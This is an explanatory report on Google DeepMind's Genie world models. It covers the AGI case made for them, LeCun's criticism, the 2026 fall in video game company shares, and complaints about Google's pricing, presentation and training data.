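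雷峰网 describes two ways Genie 4 could keep track of objects during such a task. It could track them implicitly, through the visual information it carries forward, as earlier Genie models apparently did. Or it could keep a structured record of which objects exist, where they are and what has happened to them, which would make it a little more like a game engine. Google has not disclosed which approach it uses, so the claim that Genie worlds have no stored objects is well supported for Genie 3 but only an assumption for Genie 4.

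Using two models also creates a timing problem. Genie 4 has to keep generating while Gemini computes its next instruction, or the world would freeze. 雷峰网 gives the example of a virtual motorcycle approaching a red light. Gemini detects the light and sends an instruction to slow down, but by the time it arrives, the motorcycle has moved on and braking may no longer make sense. The system could timestamp each instruction and discard outdated ones, though Google hasn't said whether it does.

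Gangwar wrote that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, "double Genie 3's limit". Google had claimed several minutes of general consistency for Genie 3, so the comparison probably refers to Genie 3's one-minute memory. Google DeepMind warns of drift after complex edits. Even with Gemini's help, this drift also becomes more noticeable as a simulation runs longer or as the user moves around.

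## Google DeepMind's case that Genie is a step toward general AI

Genie is a world model, and Google DeepMind calls world models a stepping stone to AGI. It argues that AGI would have to handle the variety of the real world, and that AI agents need practice to do so. Practice in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, while the simulators that programmers build by hand cover too few situations. A world model could generate as many practice environments as an agent needs.

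### The argument, premise by premise

In the January announcement, Rivas and colleagues wrote that "building AGI requires systems that navigate the diversity of the real world". A Go program can beat every human player without having to do this.

How convincing this argument is depends partly on the definition of AGI. If AGI only has to do most intellectual tasks, such as mathematics and legal work, it may not need to know how to walk through a forest. If it also has to run a robot that can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, the premise is close to true by definition. Google DeepMind seems to use the broader definition, because it writes about deploying agents in the physical world.

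The premise that real-world practice is slow, expensive or risky is easy to accept for robots. heise online describes the alternative to simulation as trying something millions of times and failing. If each attempt took 30 seconds, a million attempts would keep one robot busy nonstop for 347 days, while a thousand simulated robots could finish in about eight hours. Genie 3 runs in real time, so the saving would come from running many worlds at once, not from making each attempt faster. The premise is weaker for agents that work entirely on computers, because they can often practise on real software at little expense or risk.

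In a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, Parker-Holder says Genie exists because good simulators were scarce. In 2022 his team was training agents by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The team lacked environments "sufficiently rich and diverse" to produce the generality that AGI would require, so it tried what he calls the "crazy idea" of training a model to generate environments. In December 2024, Parker-Holder and colleagues also wrote that a lack of varied environments had long held back the training of general agents.

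A shortage of training environments could plausibly be holding agents back, because an agent that trains in one game can learn the quirks of that game instead of a general skill. Researchers would still have to test whether this is the main obstacle, for example by training otherwise identical agents in more or fewer worlds and comparing the results. Better learning methods or longer memory might matter more.

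Genie is supposed to end the shortage. In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter promised an "unlimited curriculum of rich simulation environments" (a curriculum is a series of training tasks). A researcher can restart an agent from the same picture, or use a promptable event to introduce something unexpected. New worlds are also useful for testing, because an agent can't have memorised a place that didn't exist during its training. heise online reports that the robotaxi company Waymo uses the same underlying model to simulate rare events, such as an elephant on the road.

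An unlimited number of worlds does not guarantee unlimited variety. Genie could generate a million meadows, and an agent might learn nearly everything useful from the first hundred. Some kinds of practice are also impossible in the current model. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 supports about a minute of continuous interaction, which is too short for cooking dinner. It also lists complex interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem.

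Generated worlds also come without goals. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3 has no information about what an agent is trying to do and only simulates the results of its actions. A researcher or another AI system still has to set a task and judge whether the agent completed it.

Even if all of this works, the skills have to carry over to the real world, and only experiments with agents, cars and robots can show whether they do. "Stepping stone" is a fairly modest conclusion because it doesn't imply that world models are sufficient for AGI. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, gives them a larger role. In a post quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that building them "has always been the plan" for reaching AGI. The Decoder traces the idea to his teenage work on AI for simulation games such as *Theme Park*.

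However, Hassabis suggested in an interview with CMSWire that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, and named continual learning, better memory, and better long-term reasoning and planning. He did not include world models in that answer, although an agent could use one to plan by simulating its options before choosing.

### How the wording changed

In December 2024, Parker-Holder and colleagues called Genie 2 "the path to solving a structural problem". The problem was how to train embodied agents (those with a real or simulated body) safely and broadly enough to progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The following August, Parker-Holder and Fruchter described world models as "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". The abstract for the NeurIPS talk on Genie 3 prefaced the same claim with "We believe". The January 2026 announcement presented Genie 3 as a way to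 support "our AGI mission" and did not call world models a stepping stone.

The phrase has since reappeared on the Genie 4 page, where it describes the ability to explore realistic environments. Google DeepMind had used nearly the same sentence on its Genie 3 page, but followed it with a promise of agents "capable of reasoning, problem solving, and real-world actions". It promises less for Genie 4, saying that training and testing agents in more lifelike environments brings them closer to "successful deployment in the physical world".

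### Why subscribers can use a research model

Google lets the public use Genie for things like driving a cat around a living room on a robot vacuum cleaner, and it is not obvious how this helps train agents. Part of Google's explanation is that nobody yet knows what world models will be used for. When a16z speedrun asked which use would reach a large scale first, Parker-Holder said it was hard to predict. He compared Genie to early language models, whose developers did not foresee "vibe coding", or writing software by describing it to an AI.

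Google has sought to learn from a widening group of people. In August 2025, it gave Genie 3 to a small group of academics and creators, partly to understand the risks. In January, it turned to subscribers to find out how people would use the technology. It is now sharing Genie 4 "to learn alongside our community".

As an example of what Google has learned, Genie's product manager, Diego Rivas, told heise online that users kept entering prompts such as "take me to New York" and "show me my hometown", which led Google to add Street View. This is good evidence that Google learns which features its subscribers want, but it is harder to see how a subscriber's one-minute visit helps an agent learn. Recordings of visits could show where the model fails to keep a world consistent, and agents could learn to imitate human behaviour from the key presses. Those would be stronger research reasons for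 public access than the general ones Google gives.

The Genie team also told heise online that "compared to LLMs [large language models], we are in 2021". OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the comparison suggests a technology that works but doesn't yet have its main product. It doesn't show that world models will improve as quickly as language models did. Parker-Holder also expects a few large companies to end up shaping the market, which is a commercial reason to attract users early.

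The researchers usually put entertainment second when they describe their aims. heise online reported that they think mainly of robotics and disaster simulation. In Google's *Ask a Techspert* interview, Parker-Holder named agent training first and education next. Fruchter brought up games and films when the interviewer asked about other uses. He also imagines a new medium somewhere between watching a film and playing a game.

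The Genie 4 page lists future applications in a different order, starting with filmmaking, then including "playful exploration" and ending with training agents, although robotics and AGI then get their own sections. Project Genie is designed for people who want to make a world and look around. Google may be developing the model mainly for research, but subscribers are mostly paying for entertainment.

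### Is predicting pixels a way of understanding the world?

In TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible*, an opinion piece published four days after the preview, Eric Hal Schwartz objected that creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean an AI understands the real one. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has a more technical version of this objection. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. His start-up, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

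LeCun agrees with Google DeepMind that AI needs world models. According to 虎嗅网's *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, he argued in a 2022 paper that they are the basis for any system that can reason, plan and act in the real world. But he disagrees about what such a model should predict. The headline of 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, a report on his lecture at the ECCV 2026 computer vision conference, uses the term 伪命题, roughly "a false problem", to sum up his view of predicting pixels.

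In the shiba inu's meadow, for example, wind moves thousands of blades of grass, and no model can predict exactly how. The dog can reach the cabin without knowing how each blade will move, but a model that generates the next picture must still draw the grass. LeCun considers this a waste of effort on details that are unpredictable and unimportant.

His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, *E*, turns the current view into a list of numbers called a representation. A predictor, *P*, takes that representation and an action and predicts the representation of the next view. Training aims to make the prediction match what the encoder produces from the real next view:

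*P*(*E*(current view), action) ≈ *E*(next view)

The system doesn't have to draw the next view, so the encoder can ignore the grass and keep the dog's distance from the cabin. But if the encoder ignored so much that it gave every view the same numbers, the predictions would always be correct but useless, so designers need some way to keep the representations informative during training.

The first Genie also compressed pictures before predicting them, so "predicting pixels" is a slight simplification. But its decoder had to turn the compressed version back into a picture, so that version had to keep details such as the grass. Researchers at AMI Labs see this as a basic difference from JEPA. JEPA has a natural structural advantage over generative world models, according to the summary of a conference talk by the company's Pascale Fung in 雷峰网's *AMI Labs 冯雁*.

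Fruchter's comparison with language models suggests the reply that a model can learn about the world by predicting it. The comparison has some force because systems built on next-word prediction later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to TeamDay's *Demis Hassabis*, a summary of a podcast interview. Likewise, a model that has to draw the same cabin from many angles would benefit from learning something about its shape.

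Whether Genie 4 has learned this is unknown. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) lists objects that viewers had seen change in Google's own footage, but points out that neither such errors nor successful clips establish whether the model has an internal representation of space. It gives the example of a bursting watermelon, which can look believable in one clip even if the model would handle force and momentum inconsistently across hundreds of variations.

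The objection also matters more for some uses than for others. A robot could use an internal world model to predict the results of its options before acting. LeCun's argument is strong here, since the robot can choose a route without predicting every blade of grass. But Google's stepping-stone argument is mainly about worlds outside the agent, where it can practise. An agent that sees through a camera needs images to practise with, which JEPA doesn't produce.

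Genie doesn't have to understand anything to be useful for training agents. Pilots can learn from a flight simulator, which doesn't understand flying, because engineers have checked its behaviour against real aircraft. Genie's worlds would need similar checks, or agents could learn habits that work only because of errors in the simulation. LeCun's approach is also unproven. Tech Times reported in June that new papers from his own circle showed that current JEPA models are brittle.

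### Could AGI arrive without generated worlds?

Language models might reach AGI first, or at least a version of it that works entirely on computers. Hassabis told CMSWire that it "remains to be seen" whether enlarging existing systems will be enough, though he leans towards thinking it won't. If it is enough, Genie could still be useful for robots, but it wouldn't have been needed for AGI.

Hassabis also concedes that language models have learned more about the world than linguists expected. In TeamDay's summary, he argues that text still can't capture how things move through space or what it is like to handle them. 虎嗅网 cites a 2024 study to support a similar view. Researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis, and it gave sensible routes but did badly when asked to take a detour, as if it had no map of the city. The result shows a weakness in that model,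 but it is much weaker evidence about the large models of late 2026, which have learned from far more than taxi directions.

LeCun goes further than Hassabis and calls large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). Louis Castricato, a computer scientist, started to feel the same way in his eighth year of studying them, AP reported in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). But even if they are right, it doesn't follow that Genie is the way forward, since LeCun himself prefers JEPA.

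Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, questions the more basic assumption that an internal representation of physical reality would produce general intelligence. She told 虎嗅网's source that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and she argues that researchers don't yet know what such a model should include.

### AGI as marketing

Schwartz also complains that Google can't announce an impressive AI system without bringing up AGI, and describes himself as sceptical, "or perhaps cynical". He has a point, since Google DeepMind has connected each of its last three Genie models to AGI, which makes a one-minute visit to a generated world sound more important.

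Parker-Holder and colleagues made this argument for Genie 2, more than a year before Project Genie opened, and Parker-Holder dates the original motive to 2022. That history counts against the idea that Google invented the argument to sell subscriptions, though people can sincerely believe something that is also good for business. "Stepping stone" is a convenient phrase for a company because it includes no date or distance, so Google could repeat it for Genie 5 and Genie 6 without anyone being able to show that it was wrong.

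The newer claim about deployment is easier to test. Researchers could train one group of robots with generated worlds and another without them, give both the same real tasks, and count how many each group completes.

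## The case that Project Genie threatens video game companies

Google opened Project Genie on January 29, 2026. The next day, investors sold shares in many of the best-known video game companies, and Unity, which makes a widely used game engine, lost about a quarter of its market value. They seem to have reasoned that if anyone can make an interactive world from a sentence, companies that make games or the tools for building them will earn less.

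### The fall on January 30

Unity's shares closed at $38.40 on Thursday and fell as low as $27.80 on Friday, according to VGC's *Numerous video game company share prices dropped*. That is a 28% fall, although VGC reported it as 35%. The shares recovered slightly and closed 24% down, according to Outlook Respawn's *From Text to 3D Worlds*. Roblox, an online platform where people play games made by other users, closed 13% down. Both companies' closing prices were six-month lows.

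Many news stories gave smaller figures because journalists wrote them before trading ended. In *Videogame stocks slide on Google's AI model*, a Reuters story from that afternoon, Kachwala (2026) reported Unity down 21%, Roblox down over 12%, and Take-Two Interactive, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, down 10%. Take-Two's fall had reached 12% by the time its chief executive discussed it a few days later with the trade newsletter The Game Business, in *Take-Two CEO*. Quinn, in *Gaming Stocks Slide After Google Unveils AI World Builder*, reported that the Polish studio CD Projekt fell 8%. Nintendo fell too, according to VGC.

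The wider market explains very little of this. The S&P 500 lost 0.4% that day and the Nasdaq composite 0.9%, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday, 1/30/2026* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *US stocks fall as investors fret over Trump’s Fed nominee, earnings, inflation* (2026) reported that investors were worried about President Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, high inflation and mixed results from technology companies. None of these is a particular problem for game companies.

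Company news explains more, especially for businesses that sell advertising. AppLovin, which places ads in mobile apps, fell 17% on the same day, even though it had stopped making games by the end of 2024. Dolphin Research's *Gaming Stocks Rout* (2026), an investor analysis published on February 2, attributed part of AppLovin's fall to Meta, which seemed to be bidding much more for ads in iPhone apps. Unity also sells mobile advertising, and Dolphin Research wrote that Unity's fall had other causes too. Roblox faced slowing user growth and political pressure over children's safety, but these long-running problems don't explain why its shares fell that Friday.

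### Why investors sold

Some premium games take five to seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars to make, as Kachwala noted. The time and expense burden publishers like Take-Two but also protect them, because few competitors can afford to make anything similar. If a world model could produce much of the scenery and movement, Take-Two would save money, but so would other developers, including small teams that couldn't compete before. Sherwood News' *Video game experts say Google's Project Genie isn't an industry killer* (2026) reported that investors expected a sharp increase in the supply of games. Established publishers could then lose more from competition than they saved on production.

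The worry about Unity was that developers might not need an engine. Dolphin Research compared Unity and Genie at each stage of making a game. Developers usually begin with a "gray-box" version, a rough model made of plain shapes, to test the layout before artists work on it. Genie could generate a similar prototype from a description. During production, it could handle lighting and simple physical reactions without Unity's software. At release, Unity adapts a game to run on many kinds of phone and computer, while Genie runs in Google's data centres and only has to send pictures to the player. Dolphin Research concluded that Genie could partly replace Unity for simple single-player games, but not for complex ones.

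Unity is free for the smallest studios, and its Pro version costs $210 a month, so a developer who switched to Genie would save little on software. The bigger savings would be on artists and programmers. Beginners might start with a world model and never learn Unity's engine, which would leave Unity with fewer paying customers later.

A rough calculation suggests that investors took this seriously enough to cut the value of Unity's engine business by up to about 60%. Dolphin Research put Unity's market value at $12.5 billion after the fall and estimated that its advertising business was worth $10 billion, which leaves $2.5 billion for the engine business. Before the 24% fall, the whole company would have been worth about $16.4 billion. Assuming the advertising business was also worth $10 billion then, the engine business was worth $6.4 billion. The engine business probably lost less than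 this calculation suggests, because the news about Meta may have reduced the value of the advertising business as well.

Roblox seemed vulnerable for a different reason. It provides both the tools for making games and the place where people play them, and Dolphin Research estimated that it keeps about 22% of what players spend. If users could make worlds elsewhere by typing a description, Roblox might have to accept a smaller share, and its players might spend more time in the worlds they made themselves.

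The technology was also improving quickly. Genie had gone from about one frame per second to 24 in about 18 months. A share price depends on a company's profits over many years, so an investor could accept that Project Genie could not compete with *Grand Theft Auto* in January and still worry about its successors.

### How the companies and analysts replied

In a response on X, which VGC reproduced, Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, argued that world models are unsuitable on their own for games that need "consistent, repeatable player experiences" because their output is not deterministic. A deterministic game gives the same result whenever the player does the same thing in the same situation. Someone who spends an hour practising a jump needs the gap to stay the same width, which Genie's predictions don't guarantee.

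Bromberg proposed that a world model generate a scene as interactive video, which Unity's software would then turn into a conventional scene with fixed objects and rules. On Unity's February 11 earnings call, he said world models were "not in any way going to replace game engines", according to Sherwood News. He also announced that a new version of Unity's own AI would let developers create complete casual games by describing them. This would help Unity keep its customers but add to the flood of new games that investors feared.

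On Take-Two's February 3 earnings call, an analyst asked whether the fall in game shares was justified. Chief executive Strauss Zelnick said he was "a little confused" by it, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Take-Two Interactive Software Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). Take-Two already had hundreds of AI projects and pilots, and he expected better tools to help its creators. He told The Game Business that Genie was "an opportunity, not a problem".

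Karl Slatoff, Take-Two's president, was blunter, saying "Genie is not a game engine." He said it looked to him more like interactive video, and that creating a world was only a small part of making a game, which also needs a story, an emotional connection and a structure of missions. He also said AI could not capture any of these, a claim much harder to defend than his point about Genie. Although a world model doesn't write missions, a language model can, and Google now uses Gemini to plan events inside Genie 4's worlds.

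David Baszucki, who runs Roblox, told investors on February 5 to distinguish between generating video and keeping a three-dimensional world synchronised for many players, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Roblox Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results Transcript* (2026). If one Roblox player moves a chair, the company's servers have to show it in the new place to everyone else, whereas Genie generates pictures for one person. However, Roblox had shown its own world model the day before the call, and Baszucki suggested that creators could use it to walk around and "paint" a world. He evidently considered the technology useful enough to develop, even if he didn't think it threatened his main business.

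These executives had an interest in reassuring shareholders, but analysts outside the companies mostly agreed. Dylan Becker of William Blair called the concerns "overblown", and Robert Coolbrith of Evercore ISI thought investors were underestimating creativity and the value of playing where one's friends play. Piotr Poniatowski of mBank called the app a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator" and pointed out that its characters couldn't crouch, climb, dodge or shoot.

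Andrew Marok of Raymond James, who upgraded Take-Two in February, argued that investors had seen that world models can generate environments and jumped to the conclusion that engines are obsolete. He wrote that commercial games are deterministic for reasons that are "structural, not cosmetic". His argument would still apply to a version of Genie with sharper pictures and longer sessions.

Joost van Dreunen, who teaches the games business at New York University, told Sherwood News that it was "naive" to think current world models were a real threat to existing companies. He had told Reuters that a real transformation would come once AI-based design created experiences "uniquely its own". His comments suggest that established companies should worry less about imitations of their games than about a new kind of entertainment that they don't make.

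### What a commercial game needs

Several of the replies were about the app's January version. Google has since improved the app, and the table compares both versions with what most commercial games provide.

| What a game needs | Project Genie in January 2026 | Project Genie in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | None; the model predicts what happens | No programmed rules announced, but Gemini plans and checks complicated events in Genie 4 |
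| Goals and scores | None | None announced, but users can request new events |
| Saved progress | Prompts and a video recording | Prompts and a video recording; Genie 3 also has "world chaining" |
| Several players | One user steering one character | No shared play announced, but users can remix each other's worlds |
| Hours of play | About one minute | About one minute with Genie 4, or three with Genie 3 |
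| Sound | None | Speech and other sounds with Genie 4 |

Live prompts partly address Poniatowski's objection, since a Genie 4 user could ask for the character to crouch. But typing a request takes several seconds, which is too long when dodging a punch.

Rules matter even when players can't see them. Many games give out rewards at random, such as a rare sword with a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in each treasure chest. Designers choose that chance carefully, because the sword loses its value if it turns up too often and players give up if it hardly ever does. In a conventional game, designers can write the number into the code. A Genie user can ask for the sword to be rare, but no setting guarantees a probability of 0.5%, and the app doesn't remember how many chests the player has opened on earlier visits.

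Publishers also depend on saved progress for much of their revenue. In the last quarter of 2025, 76% of Take-Two's net bookings, a measure of sales, came from what it calls recurrent consumer spending, which includes in-game purchases. That quarter, *Grand Theft Auto Online* added mansions. Players will pay for a mansion only if it is still there and unchanged the next day and friends can visit it, but a player who returns to a Project Genie world may find a different house.

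Shared play would be difficult to add because each player sees the world from a different position. In a shooting game, the software has to decide whether a bullet hit and show the shooter and the target the same result. A game engine can check its record of where everyone was. If each player's video is generated separately, the target might fall over in one and keep running in the other. One model could perhaps generate both views together, though Genie 4 still has trouble with several independent agents.

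Session length looks like the easiest gap to measure, and Google has tripled the length of Genie 3 sessions. But a 30-hour game would still take 600 three-minute sessions, and the player's progress would have to carry over from each one to the next. Longer sessions would also cost Google more, whereas most conventional games run on the player's own device.

Outside developers, who can now build products around Genie 4, might fill some of these gaps. A developer could write an ordinary program that keeps score and tracks what each player owns, and use Genie only for the pictures and sound. The program would still need to detect events in the generated world, such as the player picking up a coin. Another AI model could detect these from the video, but it would sometimes make mistakes. A game engine doesn't have this problem because its own code moves the coin into the player's inventory.

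The comparison is less useful for judging van Dreunen's new kind of entertainment. People might enjoy one-minute worlds as they enjoy short videos, without wanting a score or a saved mansion. Such worlds could take some of the time people spend on *Grand Theft Auto* without replacing it. Baszucki said some of Roblox's hits, such as the gardening game *Grow a Garden*, are not what people typically think of as games.

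To threaten video game companies, Project Genie would have to overcome players' dislike of AI-generated games. Sherwood News reported that in December 2025 the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a planned game after people objected to AI-generated graphics in its trailer. The Indie Game Awards withdrew its top prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* that month because the game had launched with some AI-generated textures. These reactions suggest that committed players and judges feel strongly, but they don't show how a wider audience would respond to a cheap or free product.

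### What happened to the shares afterwards

Unity's share price recovered. *Unity Climbs 4% as Google Partnership Opens Game Creation to Non-Coders* (Moadel, 2026) put it at $46.57 on the morning of October 7. That was 21% above its close on the day Project Genie opened. The shares rose 4% that morning because of a partnership with Google.

Google already had an experimental product called Playground, which lets adults make playable games by describing them. Google and Unity announced that they would combine it with Unity's technology in a more advanced tool, Unity Spark (Takahashi, 2026, *Google Playground and Unity Spark*). Playground users can use Google's gaming profiles to add leaderboards and match players for shared games, which Project Genie doesn't allow. So Google, which has one of the most advanced world models, chose to work with a game engine company when it wanted people to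 make complete games. This is better evidence for Bromberg's view than anything he told investors in February.

Unity's share price doesn't prove that its engine is safe, though, because investors may be valuing the company for its advertising business. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue from the division that includes the engine grew by only 2%, while advertising revenue in its other main division grew by 35%.

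Roblox fell 4% to $43.87 on the morning of the Google partnership. Moadel attributed the drop to a free game-making tool, promoted by Google, that competes directly with Roblox's main business. The fear was the same as in January, but this time the product was Playground, not Genie.

Most of Roblox's decline seems to have causes other than Genie. By August, the company had lost 70% of its market value, which it blamed on a shortage of viral hits, according to Multiplayer.it's *Roblox perde 70 miliardi di valore di mercato*. Even if Genie caused all of January's 13% fall, that would account for only a small part of the loss, because the remaining value then had to fall by about another 66%. Revenue growth also slowed, from 43% in the last quarter of 2025 to 16% in the third quarter of 2026, and the shares fell again after the third-quarter announcement, according to Takahashi (2026) in *Roblox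 grows revenues in Q3 by 16%, but stock falls*.

AppLovin's shares fell by as much as 40% within weeks of the new year, even though its revenue grew 66% in the last quarter of 2025, according to PocketGamer.biz's *AppLovin shares dive as much as 40% this year* (2026). They fell 16% on February 4, when a new advertising competitor opened its platform. Investors were also selling software stocks in general.

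Take-Two's share price depended heavily on *Grand Theft Auto VI*, due on November 19. The shares fell 5% on October 13 after Wells Fargo reduced its short-term estimates (Moadel, 2026, *Take-Two Interactive Slides 5% as Wells Fargo Trims Estimates Behind $300 Target*). On November 16, they dropped 7% during the day, to $217.87, and *Take-Two Interactive Drops 7% With No Confirmed Catalyst* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) found no confirmed reason. That price was slightly higher than in early June, when the shares were at $214.39.

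Technology shares in general were falling that autumn as investors turned against companies associated with AI. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, was about 15% lower in the second half of November than in early October, according to market figures accompanying Moadel's October 7 article and Phillips (2026), *Take-Two Stock Just Sank Almost 4% on the Day GTA VI Launched*.

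There is no clear sign that Genie 4 caused another sell-off. Google announced the model on October 27, and Roblox's shares fell two days later, after its quarterly results. Subscribers got Genie 4 on November 18, and Take-Two's shares fell almost 4% the next day, but *Grand Theft Auto VI* also came out that day and the whole market was down about 2%. Phillips said Take-Two fell because the game's excellent reviews had appeared a day earlier and hedge funds had bet that the shares would drop once it was on sale. These events could have hidden a small reaction to Genie 4, but nothing resembled the sudden industry-wide fall in January.

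Players were not abandoning conventional games. In the week that Genie 4 reached subscribers, *Grand Theft Auto VI*, an extremely expensive conventional game, drew players away from other games. Smith (2026) reports in *GTA VI's launch causes 26% drop in live-service game attention* that the game took a record 31.4% of all measured gaming attention in its first week. Live-service games, which companies keep updating for years, lost about a quarter of their attention.

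### What a one-day fall can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, including in futures they consider unlikely. If investors think world models might hurt Unity, its share price should fall by roughly the probability of that harm multiplied by the fraction of its value the company would lose. Unity's 24% fall could mean that investors saw an 80% chance of the company losing 30% of its value, or that they thought it would probably be fine but saw a 24% chance of it becoming worthless.

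Investors may not have made a careful estimate of this kind before selling. Months earlier, Google had already previewed Genie 3, but Dolphin Research thought investors reacted because many people could now try it and the results were better than expected. Sherwood News connected the fall in share prices to a pattern that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls the "AI Whateverpocalypse", in which investors sell shares in whatever industry the latest AI product targets. Investors who expect others to sell have a reason to sell first, whether or not the product is good.

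Unity's recovery doesn't settle whether Project Genie threatens game companies, because its October share price included advertising growth and a Google partnership that investors didn't know about in January. It will also take years for sales figures to show whether world models have made big games cheaper to produce, since a premium game takes five to seven years to make. A studio that started one on the day of the sell-off would release it between 2031 and 2033.

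## The case against how Google released it

Many people who did not think Project Genie threatened *Grand Theft Auto* still disliked the way Google released it. Their complaints ranged from the price to the source of the training data. Google usually replies that the app is an "experimental research prototype". That is a fair warning to subscribers, who can read it before they pay. It is much less useful to a game artist whose work may be in the training data, or to someone who mistakes a recording of a generated street for footage of a real one.

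### An unfinished model in an expensive plan

Google charged a premium price for Project Genie, while the label "prototype" excused its faults. Tyler Wilde wrote in PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* that "experimental research prototype" was a funny name for something Google was selling for $250 a month. TechRadar's *Google's new AI 'world model' is already hitting the games industry* (2026) described the worlds as "barely playable" and the cost as hefty.

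Besides charging subscribers, Google wanted to learn from how they used Genie. Diego Rivas, Genie's product manager, said in The Verge's *Google's AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs* that the company hoped to learn about "new use cases that we hadn't thought about". Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* quoted Google's hope that the release would "advance our research". Companies often give away unfinished software to see how people use it, but Google put Genie in its most expensive consumer plan.

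In Google's defence, it was open about much of this. On launch day, Rivas and colleagues warned that worlds might not look realistic or follow the prompt, that characters might respond poorly, and that each visit would end after 60 seconds. Shlomi Fruchter told The Verge that the app was not yet a product for everyday use. Rebecca Liao, one of the industry figures in PocketGamer.biz's *Mobile Mavens*, thought the restricted rollout had made it clear that this was an early experiment.

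But the three limitations Google listed at launch didn't include an important one, that a world might lose what the user had done in it. The same announcement praised Genie 3's "breakthrough consistency". The Verge found that one of Google's own sample worlds sometimes lost the trail of paint it was supposed to keep. Google has since become more candid. By October, it also warned on its help page that worlds could get darker over time and that picture quality could fall when its servers were busy. Google DeepMind now puts drifting details and objects first in its list of Genie 4's limitations.

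Google partly answered the complaint about cost with a price cut in May and a waitlist for cheaper Pro subscriptions in November. But it lists Genie among the reasons to buy Ultra, which weakens its best argument on price, that nobody buys the app by itself.

Eric Kress of Gossamer Consulting Group argued in PocketGamer.biz's *Google's Project Genie sparks fall in gaming shares* that Google gives up on gaming projects when they don't grow fast enough, citing the failure of Stadia, its game-streaming service. The risk of relying on Google has mattered more since November, because a developer who has built a product on Genie 4 could lose a business, whereas a subscriber who loses Project Genie loses only some prompts and brief entertainment.

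### Walks that people took for games

The title of Google's launch announcement promised "infinite, interactive worlds". Creative Bloq's summary was "infinite (for 60 seconds)". A reader could easily expect each world to continue indefinitely, though Google could reply that it meant an endless variety of worlds.

Rivas and colleagues avoided the word "game" in Google's announcement, but their examples included a racetrack and a character seen from the angle of a third-person video game, so it is not surprising that people judged the worlds as games. Jay Peters, who tested the app for The Verge, found nothing to do in them except move around. In The Stepback's *AI can't make good video game worlds yet*, he added that users couldn't take a world into a conventional game engine afterwards, since they could keep only a recording.

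Andrew Green, chief executive of the games company Storygrounds, called the app a "60-second, laggy, inconsistent tech demo that forgets its own paint trails". But he was attacking investors, and he described Google DeepMind's research as "genuinely impressive". Yoni Dayan, a production director at the game publisher Ubisoft, also blamed investors for not understanding how complex game development is.

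Google's clearest correction came in March, about six weeks after share prices fell. Alexandre Moufarek of Google DeepMind said at the Game Developers Conference (GDC) that the company was not developing Genie to replace the games industry, according to TechSpot. He also said that Genie was nowhere near the stage where someone could simply make a game with it, Wccftech (2026) reported. It would have been useful for Google to say this in its January announcement. Even so, the complaint about presentation applies more to excited headlines and investors than to Google.

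### Whose work Genie learned from

Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) accused Google of training the model on billions of hours of YouTube videos, mostly without permission, but gave no source for this. Rivas told The Verge that Google had trained Genie 3 "primarily on publicly available data from the web", and mobilegamer.biz's *Unity boss Bromberg moves to calm markets* reported that the data included publicly available video.

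Material can be "publicly available" without its owner having agreed to Google's use of it. The word "primarily" also allows for other sources that Google hasn't described. The company has not said which websites it used, how much of the footage showed video games, or whether it paid anyone for a licence. It disclosed more in the 2024 paper on the first Genie, which gave the number of clips, the search terms and the filtering method, though that Genie was a research system that Google didn't sell.

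The Verge's test produced some indirect evidence about the training data. In a world based on Nintendo's *Breath of the Wild*, the hero jumped and opened a paraglider, which surprised Peters. He suggested that Genie had learned the move from videos of people playing the game. His explanation is plausible because a still preview can show a character carrying a glider but not when he opens it. However, Genie could also have learned the move from another game with gliders.

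YouTube is a possible source of training data because Google owns it. Google trains Gemini and its video generator Veo 3 on YouTube videos, and uploaders can't opt out, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'*. That report did not mention Genie. Even an opt-out would solve only part of the problem for game companies, because fans also upload footage of their games. If a fan uploaded ten hours of *Breath of the Wild*, the fan could let Google train on it without Nintendo's consent, even though Nintendo's artists and programmers made nearly everything in the video.

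A commentator named Lewin, quoted by WN Hub, said that judges around the world were still considering whether training of this kind is legal and whether copyright exceptions might apply. He added that an entire game world might compete with official products in a way that a picture of a character doesn't. (Whether Google can keep copyrighted characters out of users' worlds is a separate problem.) If courts decide that training is legal, that will settle the legal complaint but not the objection of artists who think Google should have asked permission.

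Genie 4 made the sources harder to trace, because it builds on Gemini Omni, another model with its own training data. EU law requires companies to publish a summary of the data used to train their general-purpose AI models. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, keeps a list of these summaries called *GPAI Training Transparency*. The group couldn't find one for Gemini Omni, which appears to need one, though it calls this analysis preliminary. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the group also criticised Google for covering whole families of models with a single document, which makes it hard to work out what data went into each model.

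### Jobs and the developer survey

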